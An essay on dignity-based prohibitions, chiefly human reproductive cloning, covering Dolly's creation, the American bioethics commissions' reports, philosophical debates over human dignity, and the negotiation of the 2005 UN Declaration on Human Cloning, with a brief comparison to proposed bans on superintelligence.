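# Bans Based on Human Dignity, from Reproductive Cloning to Superintelligence

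## What a dignity-based ban is and how to judge whether it held

A dignity-based ban prohibits an act on the grounds that it violates human dignity. On this view the act is wrong in itself, so making it safe would not make it permissible. Supporters of such bans use "human dignity" to mean a worth that every human being has and that nobody may trade for benefits, but what that worth requires is disputed. Lawmakers have invoked it against reproductive cloning, which creates a child with the same nuclear genome as an existing or earlier person, and against heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo so that later generations inherit the change. The same idea underlies many laws on organ sales, surrogacy and research on older human embryos. All these laws also raise the practical question of whether a society can forbid a technology because it is wrong and make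 the ban last.

### Dolly and the cloning method

Reproductive cloning is the best-known case. Public alarm about it began on 23 February 1997, when the British newspaper *The Observer* reported that Ian Wilmut and his colleagues at the Roslin Institute in Scotland had cloned a sheep. Dolly was by then more than seven months old.

The method, somatic cell nuclear transfer, puts the nucleus of a body cell into an egg that has lost its own nucleus. Wilmut, Schnieke and colleagues (1997), in *Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells*, took udder cells from a six-year-old Finn Dorset ewe and grew them in a dish. They lowered the serum in the dish from 10 per cent to 0.5 per cent for five days to stop the cells dividing, because they thought the egg could reset a resting cell more easily. They then removed the genetic material from unfertilised eggs of Scottish Blackface ewes.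 Electrical pulses fused each udder cell with an emptied egg and started the egg developing as if a sperm had fertilised it. The embryos spent six days in the tied-off oviducts of sheep, and the team then moved those that had grown far enough into other ewes.

The team got 29 embryos fit for transfer from 277 fused eggs. They placed these in 13 ewes, which resulted in one pregnancy and one live lamb. She looked like a Finn Dorset, unlike the Blackface ewe that carried her, and genetic markers confirmed that she came from the udder cells.

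John Gurdon had cloned frogs in 1962, and Wilmut's own group had produced lambs from embryonic cells a year before the Dolly paper. Dolly was new because the nucleus came from a mature animal, as Scientific American's *A Clone in Sheep's Clothing* (1997) explained. This matters for humans because parents who cloned an adult could choose the genome after seeing how one life with it had gone, whereas a clone made from an embryo's cell is the twin of someone nobody has met yet. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission (1997), which advised President Bill Clinton, called the clone of an adult a "delayed" genetic twin. The twin would not be an exact copy, because a small part of its DNA, in the mitochondria, would come from the egg, and its upbringing would be different.

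Cloning to make a child and cloning for research are the same procedure for roughly the first six days. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, scientists then take the embryo apart to study it or to derive stem cells, which could in principle grow into tissue that a patient's immune system would accept. In reproductive cloning, a doctor places the embryo in a womb. *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), a report by the President's Council on Bioethics to George W. Bush, pointed out that legislators can therefore ban the creation of cloned embryos or ban only their transfer to a womb. Banning their creation guards better against cloned children but ends the research.

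Opponents of all human cloning reject the distinction because they consider a cloned embryo a new human organism, which would make all cloning reproductive. The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action* calls the distinction "spurious" on these grounds. People who put little or no moral weight on a six-day embryo see two different acts. Governments split along the same line over the 2005 United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning.

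### Wrong in itself, or too dangerous

Dolly the cloned sheep prompted two different kinds of official response within the year. In *Recommendations of the Commission* (1997), the American commission asked Congress to prohibit any attempt to create a child by cloning. Its members held a range of moral views, but they agreed on this because the technique was "not safe to use in humans at this time". Such a ban is risk-based, meaning that expected harm justifies it and the justification fails if someone shows that the harm is small.

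The other answer came from the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Article 11 of UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (1997) names reproductive cloning as an example of practices "contrary to human dignity", which states should not permit. The article has no safety threshold and no end date. Its drafters plainly knew how to write a risk test, since Article 5 allows research and treatment affecting a person's genome after "rigorous and prior assessment of the potential risks and benefits". For cloning they left the test out. (A declaration of this sort does not bind states as a treaty does, but the reasoning is the pure form of a dignity-based ban.)

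Most prohibitions rest on both safety and dignity. The President's Council on Bioethics found cloning to produce children "not only unsafe but also morally unacceptable". The New Atlantis' *Part Five* calls it "inherently unethical" and adds that the first attempts would be dangerous experiments on children who could not consent. When a ban has both grounds, it is hard to tell which one it depends on. In 2002, by the Council's count, more than 90 per cent of attempts to start a clonal pregnancy in animals ended without a live birth, and many of the animals that survived were deformed or ill. While the risks are that high, someone who cares only about safety and someone who cares only about dignity will support the same law. They would disagree only if cloning became about as safe as ordinary conception, which has not happened.

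The Council argued that nobody could ethically establish whether cloning is safe in humans, because doing so would require trying it on children, which would itself breach research ethics. If this is right, a safety objection can support a permanent ban without an appeal to dignity. But the argument may rule out too much. The first birth from in vitro fertilisation, in 1978, was also a trial on a child who had no say, and few people now think it should never have happened. Animal research can reduce the expected danger before any human attempt, even if it cannot eliminate it.

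Objections based on risk and on dignity also overlap. Many of the moral worries about cloning are themselves predictions, such as that a cloned child would live in the shadow of the original or that parents would come to see children as products. The 1997 commission listed such worries and set them aside for further thought. Five years later the Council considered much the same worries and found them sufficient grounds for an indefinite ban, though no laboratory result had settled the matter in between. The two bodies differed over what to do with fears that an experiment is unlikely to confirm or dispel.

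### Permanent bans and moratoria

How long a ban lasts is separate from why it exists. A permanent ban has no end date, but a later parliament can repeal it unless its supporters have entrenched it in a constitution or treaty that an ordinary majority cannot change. A moratorium ends on a stated date or once a stated condition is met.

The commission of 1997 wanted a moratorium. Its proposed law had a sunset clause, so the prohibition would have lapsed after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. An oversight body would have reported on the science and the ethics before the deadline. "Time is an ally", the commissioners wrote, because animal research would continue and the public could debate the question. Critics disagreed. The ETC Group, a campaign organisation then called RAFI, said that "a five year ban is no ban at all" and expected the law to expire at about the time cloning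 became commercially attractive. That is a fair objection to any moratorium with a fixed end date. Defenders of a moratorium can reply that a permanent ban fixes a judgement when people know least about what they are judging.

In 2002 the President's Council on Bioethics unanimously recommended a permanent ban on cloning to produce children and, by a majority of ten of its seventeen members, a four-year moratorium on research cloning. The Council reported that when members stated their own views on research cloning, seven would have allowed it under regulation, seven would have banned it and only three preferred a pause. The majority for the moratorium combined members who wanted a permanent ban with members who wanted more evidence.

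The members wanted more than a moratorium on cloning children, warning that a moratorium alone might forfeit the "best chance to get a permanent ban on this practice before it occurs". Their reason is relevant to every pre-emptive ban, meaning a ban that lawmakers adopt before the technology exists, works reliably or is in use. Before the practice occurs, there are no clinics with staff to pay and no parents or cloned children to speak up for it, so a ban doesn't have to take something away from anyone, as a later ban would.

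### Four outcomes

An enacted ban can have four outcomes. It has *held* if the forbidden act does not occur, or occurs so rarely that the authorities can treat it as a crime, and if the wording keeps its original reach. It has *eroded* if legislators or courts have narrowed it through exceptions, reinterpretation or amendment while it formally remains. It is *evaded* if people get what it forbids abroad or illegally while the text stays unchanged. It is *symbolic* if it states a moral position but has no enforcement or no effect on what anyone does. These outcomes can overlap. For example, a country may keep a strict statute while its courts allow an exception and its citizens travel abroad for what is still forbidden.

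Classifying a ban requires knowing whether the banned act has occurred, whether anyone has narrowed the text, whether people get around the ban, and whether the act would have occurred without it.

Narrowing is the easiest to check, since amendments and judgments are public. Evasion also tends to leave traces, in the records of foreign clinics or in court cases over a child's parentage. It is sometimes hard to tell whether the act has occurred. Clonaid, a company that the Raëlian religious movement founded in 1997, announced the birth of a cloned girl in December 2002 and claimed fourteen cloned children by 2004. It allowed no independent tests, and hardly anyone believed it. But a real cloned child would look like any other child, and parents who had broken the law would have good reason to keep quiet, so the evidence usually supports only the claim that no case is known.

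### Would it have happened anyway?

The hardest question is what would have happened without the ban, because nobody can observe that. If nobody wants to do what a ban forbids, nobody will break it. When Clinton called for a moratorium on human cloning in 1997, MIT Technology Review's *Good-bye Dolly* remarked that it "stops nothing", since no such work was known to be under way. The New Atlantis judged his ban on federal funding largely symbolic as well, because Congress had already barred federal money for creating human embryos for research. Although neither measure failed, they don't show that a ban can restrain anybody.

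*Human reproductive cloning* (Greely, 2020), by a Stanford law professor, gives the fullest statement of why the absence of cloned babies is puzzling. Scientists proved in 2013 that they could clone human embryos. In January 2018, a Chinese team reported the first cloned monkeys, with two live births from about 80 embryos, which showed that the method could produce a living primate. Many countries had never banned reproductive cloning. Yet as of February 2020, Greely knew of no cloned baby and no serious attempt at one, and was most surprised that nobody was announcing a plan to try, as several people had in the years just after Dolly.

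Greely saw no cloners even where the law allows cloning, which suggests that law is not the whole explanation for their absence. Greely also considered other causes. Researchers had learned to turn ordinary skin cells into something close to embryonic stem cells without using an egg or embryo, which removed much of the medical reason for perfecting human cloning. People who hoped to design a child had turned their attention to the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Others may have been frightened by the three-year prison sentence a Chinese court gave He Jiankui, who had edited the embryos of babies later born. Greely found these explanations unsatisfying and called the absence of cloners "a real mystery", since grieving parents, ambitious scientists and self-absorbed billionaires still seemed likely customers or providers.

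His evidence counts against the view that bans alone prevent the birth of cloned children, but it does not show that the bans had no effect. A scientist in a country without a ban may still need journals, funders and colleagues in countries that have one. Bans may also change what people want. The Council hoped that its ban would serve as "a source of moral instruction", and if such laws did lead people to find cloning repugnant, they are partly responsible for the low demand in 2020. In that case, a critic who says that nobody wanted to clone a child anyway is counting an effect of the ban as evidence against it. Nobody has a good way to tell how much of the low demand was due to the bans.

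An attempt that the authorities stopped is better evidence that a ban worked than years without a known violation. Cloning offers a partial example. The American Food and Drug Administration halted the Raëlians' work at a laboratory in West Virginia, but the group then moved to the Bahamas and still produced no cloned child that anyone could verify. This suggests that biological obstacles held it back at least as much as regulators did. The lack of known cloned children before 2013 is also weak evidence, because researchers who were trying hard to grow cloned human embryos for stem cells kept failing. A ban on selling kidneys is easier to judge. Sick people want kidneys and surgeons know how to transplant them, so if sales are rare where the law forbids them, the law is a plausible cause.

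People who want to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks, cite these bans because they are constantly told that nobody can stop a technology. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre 2024) responds by listing technologies that humanity has chosen not to develop or has stopped advancing, including human cloning and germ-line engineering. Aguirre's position on superhuman AI is "Not now, perhaps not ever", but his reasons are mostly about risk, above all the risk that people would lose control of such systems. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead cites the ban on chemical weapons. The cloning ban especially appeals to people who want a permanent rule, since a ban based on wrongness does not lapse when a developer produces reassuring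 safety tests. It is weaker as evidence that such a rule would hold for AI, because several large companies have made general-purpose AI at or above the human level their stated goal, as Aguirre notes, while Greely could not find one person who would say publicly that he meant to clone a child.

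## Whether human dignity can justify a prohibition

A ban that rests on the wrongness of an act needs an account of what makes the act wrong, and many bioethicists doubt that human dignity supplies one. In *Dignity is a useless concept*, the American bioethicist Ruth Macklin (2003) argued that appeals to dignity in medicine are either vague versions of more precise ideas or mere slogans. She understood talk of dying with dignity, for example, as a demand for autonomy, meaning that patients should make their own decisions about life-sustaining treatment. In other contexts, according to the summary in *Human Dignity and Bioethics* (President's Council on Bioethics, 2008), she took the word to mean respect for persons, confidentiality or a ban on discrimination. She concluded that medical ethics could drop it "without any loss of content".

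If Macklin is right, dignity provides no separate reason to ban cloning. Supporters of a ban would have to show that cloning overrides somebody's choices or harms somebody. The parents would have chosen it, and the child does not yet exist, so the ban's supporters would probably end up arguing about risk.

### Replies to Macklin and Pinker

The usual counterexample to Macklin is voluntary slavery. A man who freely signs himself into slavery exercises his autonomy, so if dignity is only autonomy, the contract does not violate it. *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* makes this point and adds that only some libertarians would accept the result. Macklin's defenders can answer that slavery destroys the man's power to make later choices, so concern for autonomy is enough to forbid it.

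That answer does not help with people who have no autonomy to protect. *Dignity as recognition respect* discusses Charlie Gard, Alfie Evans and Isaiah Haastrup, three gravely ill British infants whose parents fought hospitals in court over life support, and argues that dignity can extend to someone who cannot yet make choices. Macklin could reply that "respect for persons", the other half of her formula, already covers infants. But then respect for persons must include respect for a worth that does not depend on the ability to choose. Her opponents call that worth dignity, so the disagreement is mostly about terminology. *The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated* (2020) reviews the replies to Macklin and finds that some attacked a claim she had not made, while others made a strong case that dignity has further uses.

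The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The Stupidity of Dignity* (2008), thought the concept was dangerous as well as redundant. He called it relative, because judgements of what is undignified vary with time and place. Leon Kass, the first chairman of the President's Council, had written that licking an ice cream cone in public was shameful, while Pinker saw nothing wrong with it. But Pinker was describing something people perceive in others from signs such as composure and cleanliness, whereas defenders of dignity-based bans mean a worth that everyone has equally, regardless of appearance. His objection still has some force against them, because people who agree that everyone has equal worth may disagree about which acts violate it.

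Pinker also called dignity fungible, meaning that people readily trade it for other goods, as patients do for their health when they have a colonoscopy. A similar reply is that the patient has put up with embarrassment, but nobody thinks the patient is now worth less.

Pinker's remaining charge, that dignity can be harmful, is harder to answer. Despots and religious censors have justified repression as a defence of dignity, and outsiders can use the concept to condemn an act that everyone involved has chosen. Pinker accepted that a voluntary loss of dignity might in theory harm third parties, for instance if dwarf-tossing encouraged people to mistreat dwarfs, but he wanted evidence of such harm before a legislature acted. The theologian Paul Griffiths replied in First Things' *The Very Autonomous Steven Pinker*, and Commonweal reported his objection that autonomy is no simpler an idea than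 dignity. That objection is fair, but it doesn't tell a legislature when it may override people's own choices.

### Empowerment and constraint

In *Human Dignity in Bioethics and Biolaw* (2001), the legal theorists Deryck Beyleveld and Roger Brownsword distinguished dignity as empowerment from dignity as constraint, a distinction that explains much of this dispute. Dignity as empowerment protects people's choices. People have dignity because they can direct their own lives, and others must not interfere without their consent. Dignity as constraint limits people's choices, including choices about their own bodies, whether or not they consent. Beyleveld and Brownsword favoured empowerment. *The Concept of Dignity and Its Use in End-of-Life Debates* finds a similar distinction in England and France, where dignity sometimes means respect for autonomy and sometimes respect for humanity.

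Macklin's thesis that dignity means no more than respect for autonomy is plausible for dignity as empowerment, which is close to autonomy. It fails for dignity as constraint, because a principle that overrides consent cannot be the same as respect for consent. Whether the state should enforce such a principle is a separate question, which French courts considered in a case about dwarf-throwing.

Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism, earned money in discotheques by letting customers throw him onto an air bed while he wore protective clothing. In October 1991 the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge, a town south of Paris, banned one of the shows. The administrative court in Versailles annulled the ban because local conditions did not suggest a threat to public order. In 1995 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, restored the ban despite Wackenheim's consent and safety equipment.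 The judges held that respect for human dignity is part of public order, so a mayor may forbid an attraction that violates it even without a particular local danger.

He then complained of discrimination to the United Nations Human Rights Committee. He argued that there was no work for dwarfs in France and that dignity consists in having a job. In 2002 the Committee ruled against him. It accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public order, and that public order could include considerations of human dignity.

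Both sides in this case appealed to dignity, Wackenheim as empowerment and the French authorities as constraint. His argument is strong because the ban took away the livelihood of the man whose dignity it was supposed to protect, and overrode his own judgment about whether the work degraded him. A defender of the ban can answer that the customers were using a person as a projectile because of his body, and that this is wrong even if he consents. If the defender adds that the show led the public to despise other people with dwarfism, the argument becomes one about harm, and Pinker's demand for evidence applies. The Conseil d'État did not ask for such evidence. It also did not define dignity, so its ruling gives little help in deciding which other jobs the same principle would cover.

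Cloning differs from dwarf-throwing because the person whose dignity is at stake cannot give or refuse consent. A ban would constrain the parents, but its defenders could say it protects the child's power to direct its own life. Cloning's opponents therefore draw on both ideas of dignity, often without saying which one they mean.

### Kant, Kass and Habermas

The usual philosophical starting point is Immanuel Kant's rule that one must never treat a person merely as a means, but always also as an end. The rule seems to forbid parents from cloning a dying child to replace it, or from cloning to get a matching bone marrow donor. But it is hard to apply because it forbids only treating a person merely as a means. Parents have always had children partly for their own reasons, such as wanting an heir or company in old age, and they usually love the children anyway.

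The ethicist Ronald Green has offered a cautious Kantian defence of reproductive technology. Takala and Häyry (2025) explain his view in *Pure Cloning*: people constantly use one another in buying, selling and hiring, and they treat someone as a mere means only if that person would not rationally consent. Green thought that parental love almost always prevails, so a cloned child would have reason to consent to its existence. Takala and Häyry object that nobody can ask a child who does not exist, and that the supposed consent is a guess. Their objection weakens Green's defence but does not restore the case against cloning. Kant's rule gives a reason to condemn certain motives for cloning a child, but not obviously the technique.

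Kass thought it was a mistake to demand a complete argument. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, written in 1997 while the National Bioethics Advisory Commission was still deliberating, he granted that repugnance is not an argument but claimed that in crucial cases it expresses a wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words. Few people, he argued, could fully justify their horror of incest or cannibalism, yet few would think the horror groundless for that reason.

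Repugnance can be a reason to look for a wrong, but it is a weak reason to send anyone to prison, because it has a poor record. Many people once felt it towards interracial marriage. Kass came to prominence in the 1970s by condemning in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which, as Pinker pointed out, the public soon accepted. Kass admitted that people now calmly accept some things that used to disgust them. His defenders therefore need a way to tell wise repugnance from prejudice, and any test they propose will be an argument that critics can examine.

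The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought the wrong lay in the relation between a child and whoever chose its genome. According to Takala and Häyry, he held that a human being is partly "made", through upbringing and later choices, and partly "grown", through a biological inheritance that nobody planned. Democratic equality requires people to respect both parts in one another. Adults can dispute and reject their upbringing, but they can't do the same with a genome their parents selected, so the parents have a kind of authorship over them that no citizen should have over another.

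An obvious objection to Habermas is that no child chooses its genes. He can reply that he objects to parents acting as a child's author by selecting its genome, whereas chance is not an author. Takala and Häyry point out that an argument based on choice would count against all reproduction, since no child agrees to be born either. A better objection to Habermas is that a genome leaves much about a person undetermined. A clone raised decades later in another family would be far from predictable, even to parents who thought they knew what they were getting.

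Michael Sandel, a political philosopher who sat on the President's Council, also rejected the argument from the child's lack of choice. He objected instead to the parents' wish for control, which he thought makes them forget that a new life is partly a gift. He feared that people who see their own and their children's talents as chosen will feel less solidarity with others. His objection doesn't require believing that genes fix a life, but it does assume a view of parenthood that some parents do not share.

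### Cloning as safe as IVF

Suppose that cloning a child became as safe as IVF for both the child and the woman carrying it. The 2002 case by the President's Council on Bioethics is a good one to test against this scenario, because the Council foresaw that safety might become a "vanishing objection" and tried to say what objections would remain.

If cloning were safe, the medical objections would disappear, and so would most of the argument from consent. Nobody consents to being conceived, and the Council gave special weight to the lack of consent because cloning would expose a child to exceptional danger. The Council also feared that clinics would pay poor women to supply eggs, because animal work suggested that one success might take several hundred eggs. If cloning also became as efficient as IVF, the problem would be no greater than it already is in fertility treatment.

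The argument that nobody could ethically run the trials needed to make cloning safe is a reason to condemn anyone who runs them. It doesn't apply to couples who use cloning afterward, because once the knowledge exists, using it puts no further child at unusual risk. The Council took a similar view of IVF. It thought the first attempts might have been unethical experiments even though they turned out well.

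A weaker form of the argument about identity survives. A clone would grow up knowing how someone with the same genome had looked and aged, and perhaps what that person had died of. Identical twins seem unharmed by sharing a genome, but the Council answered that twins start life together, and neither has to follow a life that everyone has already seen. This worry is plausible, though Takala and Häyry call it "pure speculation". The Council also worried about families in which a mother has given birth to her own twin. Both worries could support a risk-based ban for a long time, but studies of cloned children could eventually show them to be wrong.

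Much of the argument about eugenics does not apply when cloning involves no improvement. Takala and Häyry define "pure" cloning as copying a genome without changing it, and they complain that both sides in the debate usually argue about enhancement instead. A sterile man who clones himself to have a related child is not trying to improve anyone, though the argument still applies to a couple who want the genome of a chess champion. Only some members of the Council endorsed the eugenics argument.

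The argument that cloning is a form of manufacture does not depend on whether cloning is safe. Parents who conceive a child, even by IVF, do not choose the child's genetic makeup, whereas parents who clone choose all of it in advance. The Council held that this degree of control turns begetting into making, and that a child who comes into the world as its parents did is their equal in a way that a product is not. Critics can point out that parents already screen embryos for disease and sometimes choose a child's sex. The Council replied that these practices involve much less control, and that the comparison might be a reason to reconsider them.

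This argument risks insulting the clone. If a child's equal dignity comes from how it was conceived, a clone would seem to have less. Nobody wants to say so, and Takala and Häyry recall that Vatican representatives quickly withdrew a suggestion that clones would have no souls. The argument works only if the clone has full dignity and its makers wrong it by treating it as a product. It then depends on whether choosing a child's genome treats the child as a product, even when the parents go on to love the child for its own sake. The Council thought the act "teaches a different lesson" whatever the parents feel, but this will not persuade people who see the genome as a modest part of who someone is.

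The President's Council on Bioethics granted that there might be cases in which cloning would not be wrong. It compared them to the case of a brother and sister, separated at birth, who fall in love without knowing they are related. Sympathy for such a couple does not lead anyone to repeal the law against incest. In an endnote, the Council recorded that one or two members might someday accept cloning in rare defensible cases, if there were a way to confine it to them. The Council's argument is partly about where the law should draw the line, and it is weaker than the claim that cloning always violates dignity. A speaker at a Council meeting in December 2005 noted that the cloning report had left dignity unanalysed, which led some readers to doubt that it contained a cogent dignity argument for a ban.

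The law professor Judith Daar argued in *The Prospect of Human Cloning* (2003) that neither a utilitarian weighing of benefits and harms nor an ethics of duty would justify a ban on safe cloning. But the case for cloning is also weak. In a rough utilitarian calculation for 5,000 cloned children a year, Takala and Häyry put the benefits at about $51 billion and the costs at no more than about $10 billion. They rejected their own result because nearly all of the benefit came from counting each new life as worth $10 million to society. Without that figure, the research costs roughly equal the benefit to the parents. The stakes on both sides may therefore be lower than the debate suggests, which makes a ban based on a contested moral objection easier to enact than a similar ban on a treatment that many people need.

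### Two commissions and a double condition

The two American commissions recommended different kinds of ban because they sought agreement on different grounds. The 1997 commission settled for a temporary ban because, as Daar notes, safety was the only ground its diverse members shared. It left what the President's Council on Bioethics later called the "deeper and more permanent moral concerns" for further deliberation. The Council made those concerns part of its unanimous case for a permanent ban.

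Members of the President's Council on Bioethics all agreed that a child has full human worth, but they disagreed about a cloned embryo a few days old and split ten to seven over research cloning. According to the Council's summary, opponents held that it was wrong to create human life in order to destroy it. Most supporters gave the early embryo an intermediate worth, which would allow important research in the first fourteen days under strict rules, and a few gave it no special status. An appeal to human dignity could not settle the dispute, because the members disagreed about who has dignity.

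A 2010 proposal tried to combine the two approaches. Bernard Lo, a bioethicist and physician, and his colleagues took no position on whether cloning would be acceptable if it were safe. According to Biopolitical Times' *Cellular reprogramming and bans on reproductive cloning*, they recommended an indefinite ban that would last until there was persuasive evidence that cloning was safe and society agreed that it was acceptable. They insisted that the ban should end only if legislators debated the matter and decided to lift it, not merely because nobody had renewed it.

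This is formally a moratorium, but it is much harder to wait out than one with an end date. Reassuring animal studies would meet only half of its requirements. Lo and colleagues also avoided having to define dignity by leaving the moral question to the public. The weakness is that they didn't specify how much agreement was required, so a legislature could claim that a bare majority vote was enough.

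### How long the ground lasts

A dignity argument against a technology still applies if the technology becomes safer. This is true of autonomous weapons as well as cloning. Some opponents of these weapons say that a machine's decision to kill a person violates that person's dignity, and greater accuracy would not address that objection. Safety arguments can stop applying, and The New Atlantis saw a sign of this in proposals to revisit cloning bans after a few years, which make sense only if the objection might go away.

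But a sunset clause need not end a ban if moral opposition persists. California adopted a five-year moratorium on human cloning in 1997. Daar records that the state made the ban permanent in September 2002, a few months before the moratorium was due to expire. In a Gallup poll taken the day after the news about Dolly, 88 per cent of American adults had said that human cloning would be morally wrong and 6 per cent that it would be acceptable.

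Agreement of this kind can also fade. Takala and Häyry note that the indignation over the first IVF birth in 1978 wore off long ago, and they think the same could easily happen with cloning. Unlike cloning, however, IVF was available to large numbers of infertile couples, and the public came to know healthy children born through it. As long as a ban on cloning holds, people cannot get to know cloned children in the same way, so the ban helps preserve the opinion it depends on.

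People can support a dignity-based ban without agreeing on what dignity means, as the members of the President's Council did when they gave different weight to different objections. This makes such a ban easier to pass but leaves more for judges to decide later. In Germany, judges must interpret the word because the Basic Law opens by declaring human dignity inviolable. A court that understood dignity as constraint could uphold a cloning ban even if cloning were safe, while one that understood it as empowerment might ask why the state was stopping an infertile couple from having the only genetically related child they could have.

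## The 2005 United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning

Between 2001 and 2005, governments at the United Nations agreed that nobody should clone a child, but they failed to write a treaty against it because they disagreed about cloning embryos for research. In 2005 the General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration instead. States with opposite laws on research cloning can each claim to follow it.

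### Two rival treaties

In August 2001, France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly to take up a treaty against reproductive cloning that would not cover research cloning. In December the Assembly set up a committee, open to every member state, to consider the proposal, but the narrow approach then lost supporters. *Negotiating the UN Declaration on Human Cloning* (Arsanjani, 2006), an account by a lawyer in the UN's Office of Legal Affairs, lists ten states that sponsored the first resolution and later opposed its approach, including Italy, Spain, Nigeria and Uganda.

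Most of the ten joined Costa Rica, which submitted a draft treaty against all human cloning in April 2003. That autumn the Assembly's legal committee, on which every member state sits, received two draft resolutions, one for a total ban and one for a narrower ban. The United Nations' official chronology, *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*, lists 45 sponsors for the total ban, including the United States, and 14 for the narrower one, including Belgium, Brazil, China, Japan and the United Kingdom.

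The narrower draft would have required states to ban reproductive cloning and to control other cloning, including cloning for research, through a ban, a moratorium or legislation, whichever each state preferred. Arsanjani calls this a substantial compromise for the United Kingdom, which had first wanted to leave research entirely to national law. Supporters of a total ban still rejected the draft. According to *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017), they feared that a treaty against reproductive cloning alone would implicitly endorse cloning for research.

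On 6 November 2003 Iran, speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the matter for two years. The motion passed 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, according to the press release the United Nations issued that day. France, Germany, Belgium, China and the United Kingdom all voted for delay, although they wanted a ban on reproductive cloning. The United States, which had lobbied hard for a vote on the drafts according to CBS News' *U.N. Shelves Cloning Ban*, voted against the delay. The supporters of a narrow treaty probably feared that the broader draft would win. Arsanjani suggests that some also hoped the 2004 American election would bring in a more flexible administration.

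In December, the Assembly agreed by consensus to cut the delay to one year. The United Nations' *General Assembly Decides to Include Item on Reproductive Cloning in Its Agenda* reports that the British delegate was "profoundly disappointed" by the attempt to overturn the committee's vote and announced that his country would never join a treaty aimed at a worldwide ban on therapeutic cloning. Because a treaty binds only the states that join it, the United States and Costa Rica might have won every UN vote without stopping research in any country that wanted to do it.

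### From treaty to declaration

Supporters reintroduced the same two proposals in 2004 with more sponsors, over sixty for the total ban and over twenty for the narrow one. Neither side had changed its position. On 19 November the committee avoided another close vote by setting aside a treaty for the time being and agreeing to negotiate a declaration based on an Italian text. The Islamic states insisted on consensus, which by then was possible only for a text that required neither side to give up its position.

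The negotiators met for three days in February 2005 and did not reach consensus. When the committee voted on 18 February, Belgium proposed three amendments. Only one passed, by 59 to 47, with Costa Rica and the United States among those voting against. It added to the preamble a reference to Article 11 of UNESCO's 1997 declaration, which names reproductive cloning as contrary to human dignity. The United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005) lists the three amendments and each country's votes.

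Belgium also tried to delete a paragraph on protecting human life, and lost by 57 to 48. Its remaining amendment would have called on states to prohibit reproductive cloning outright, and to prohibit other forms of cloning only "inasmuch as" they were incompatible with human dignity. It lost by 55 to 52, with 42 abstentions. Germany, which had helped start the process in order to ban reproductive cloning, abstained.

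The amendment, a plain call to ban the cloning of children, therefore failed by three votes, though hardly anyone present defended the practice. The states that defeated it also opposed cloning children, but Arsanjani explains that they objected to the amendment because it distinguished reproductive from research cloning and did not mention human life. As a result, the final Declaration mentions reproductive cloning only in the preamble, in words that the leading opponents of cloning had voted to keep out.

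The committee approved the text by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions. On 8 March 2005 the full Assembly adopted it by 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 states absent. Seven of the absent states, including Russia and Nigeria, later told the Secretariat that they had meant to vote in favour. Their votes would have raised support to 91 of the 191 members, still slightly less than half.

### "Inasmuch as"

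The central paragraph of the UN General Assembly's *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005) asks governments to ban all kinds of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with the protection of human life. "Inasmuch as" can mean "because", in which case the Assembly declared that all human cloning violates human dignity and that states should therefore ban all of it. The phrase can also mean "to the extent that", in which case states should ban only the forms that violate human dignity, and the Assembly did not specify which ones do.

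The French and Spanish versions favour the second reading. Arsanjani notes that they use *dans la mesure où* and *en la medida en que*, which both mean "to the extent that". The Declaration does not define human dignity and has no body to interpret it, so each government has to decide for itself what it is supposed to forbid.

Taken literally, the second reading applies to reproductive cloning too. Belgium's amendment would have attached the qualification only to other forms of cloning, whereas the adopted text attaches it to all cloning. A government that thought cloning a child was compatible with human dignity could claim that the paragraph did not cover it. The preamble counts heavily against that claim, because it repeats UNESCO's statement that reproductive cloning is contrary to human dignity. But on this reading, the only firm statement against cloning a child is a quotation from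 an earlier declaration, which was not binding either.

Other phrases are just as loose. The declaration calls on states to protect human life "adequately", without defining when human life begins, and to prohibit genetic engineering techniques that "may be" contrary to human dignity. It also calls on them to pass laws to this effect "without delay", even though these duties are vague. The preamble cites medical, psychological and social dangers and the exploitation of women, as well as dangers to human dignity, so a state could support the text because of the risks alone.

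South Africa abstained. Its delegate said the drafters had made the language ambiguous on purpose so that states could continue research under their own laws. He argued that therapeutic cloning was consistent with the Declaration because it aimed to protect human life. The American delegate, by contrast, welcomed the committee's text as a call to prohibit all human cloning, and argued that nobody should produce a human life in order to destroy it for someone else's benefit.

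Journalists and campaigners also disagreed about what the declaration covered. UN News' *General Assembly approves declaration banning all forms of cloning* (2005) reported that the ban included cloning for medical treatment. The campaign group C-Fam celebrated a "historic pro-life victory" in *UN General Assembly Calls on Nations to Ban All Forms of Human Cloning*. But when the committee approved the same wording in February, McCook's *UN bans reproductive cloning* reported that the text did not explicitly address therapeutic cloning, and cited a diplomat who called it intentionally ambiguous.

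### Votes and positions

China, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom were among the 34 states that voted against the Declaration, although all four opposed reproductive cloning. Their delegates objected that others could read the text as a call to ban research cloning as well. According to the United Nations record of the Assembly meeting, the British delegate blamed the failure to agree on a treaty on the "intransigence" of states that would not let others permit controlled research. Singapore's delegate noted that states still unanimously opposed reproductive cloning and complained that others had "hijacked" the initiative.

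One cannot infer a country's position on research cloning from its vote on the declaration. Norway and Canada both voted no, even though they prohibited both kinds of cloning. Norway's delegate saw no merit in a non-binding declaration without consensus, and Canada voted no partly because the negotiations had spread into reproductive rights. Russia would have voted yes, but its delegate hoped that states would ban reproductive cloning and leave room for therapeutic cloning.

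Delegates also had different reasons for opposing reproductive cloning. Sweden's delegate thought it violated human dignity, while France's stressed the threat of dangerous experiments. India's cited doubts about its safety, success and usefulness as well as its ethics. A treaty limited to reproductive cloning could have accommodated all of these reasons, since states could have agreed to forbid it without agreeing on why.

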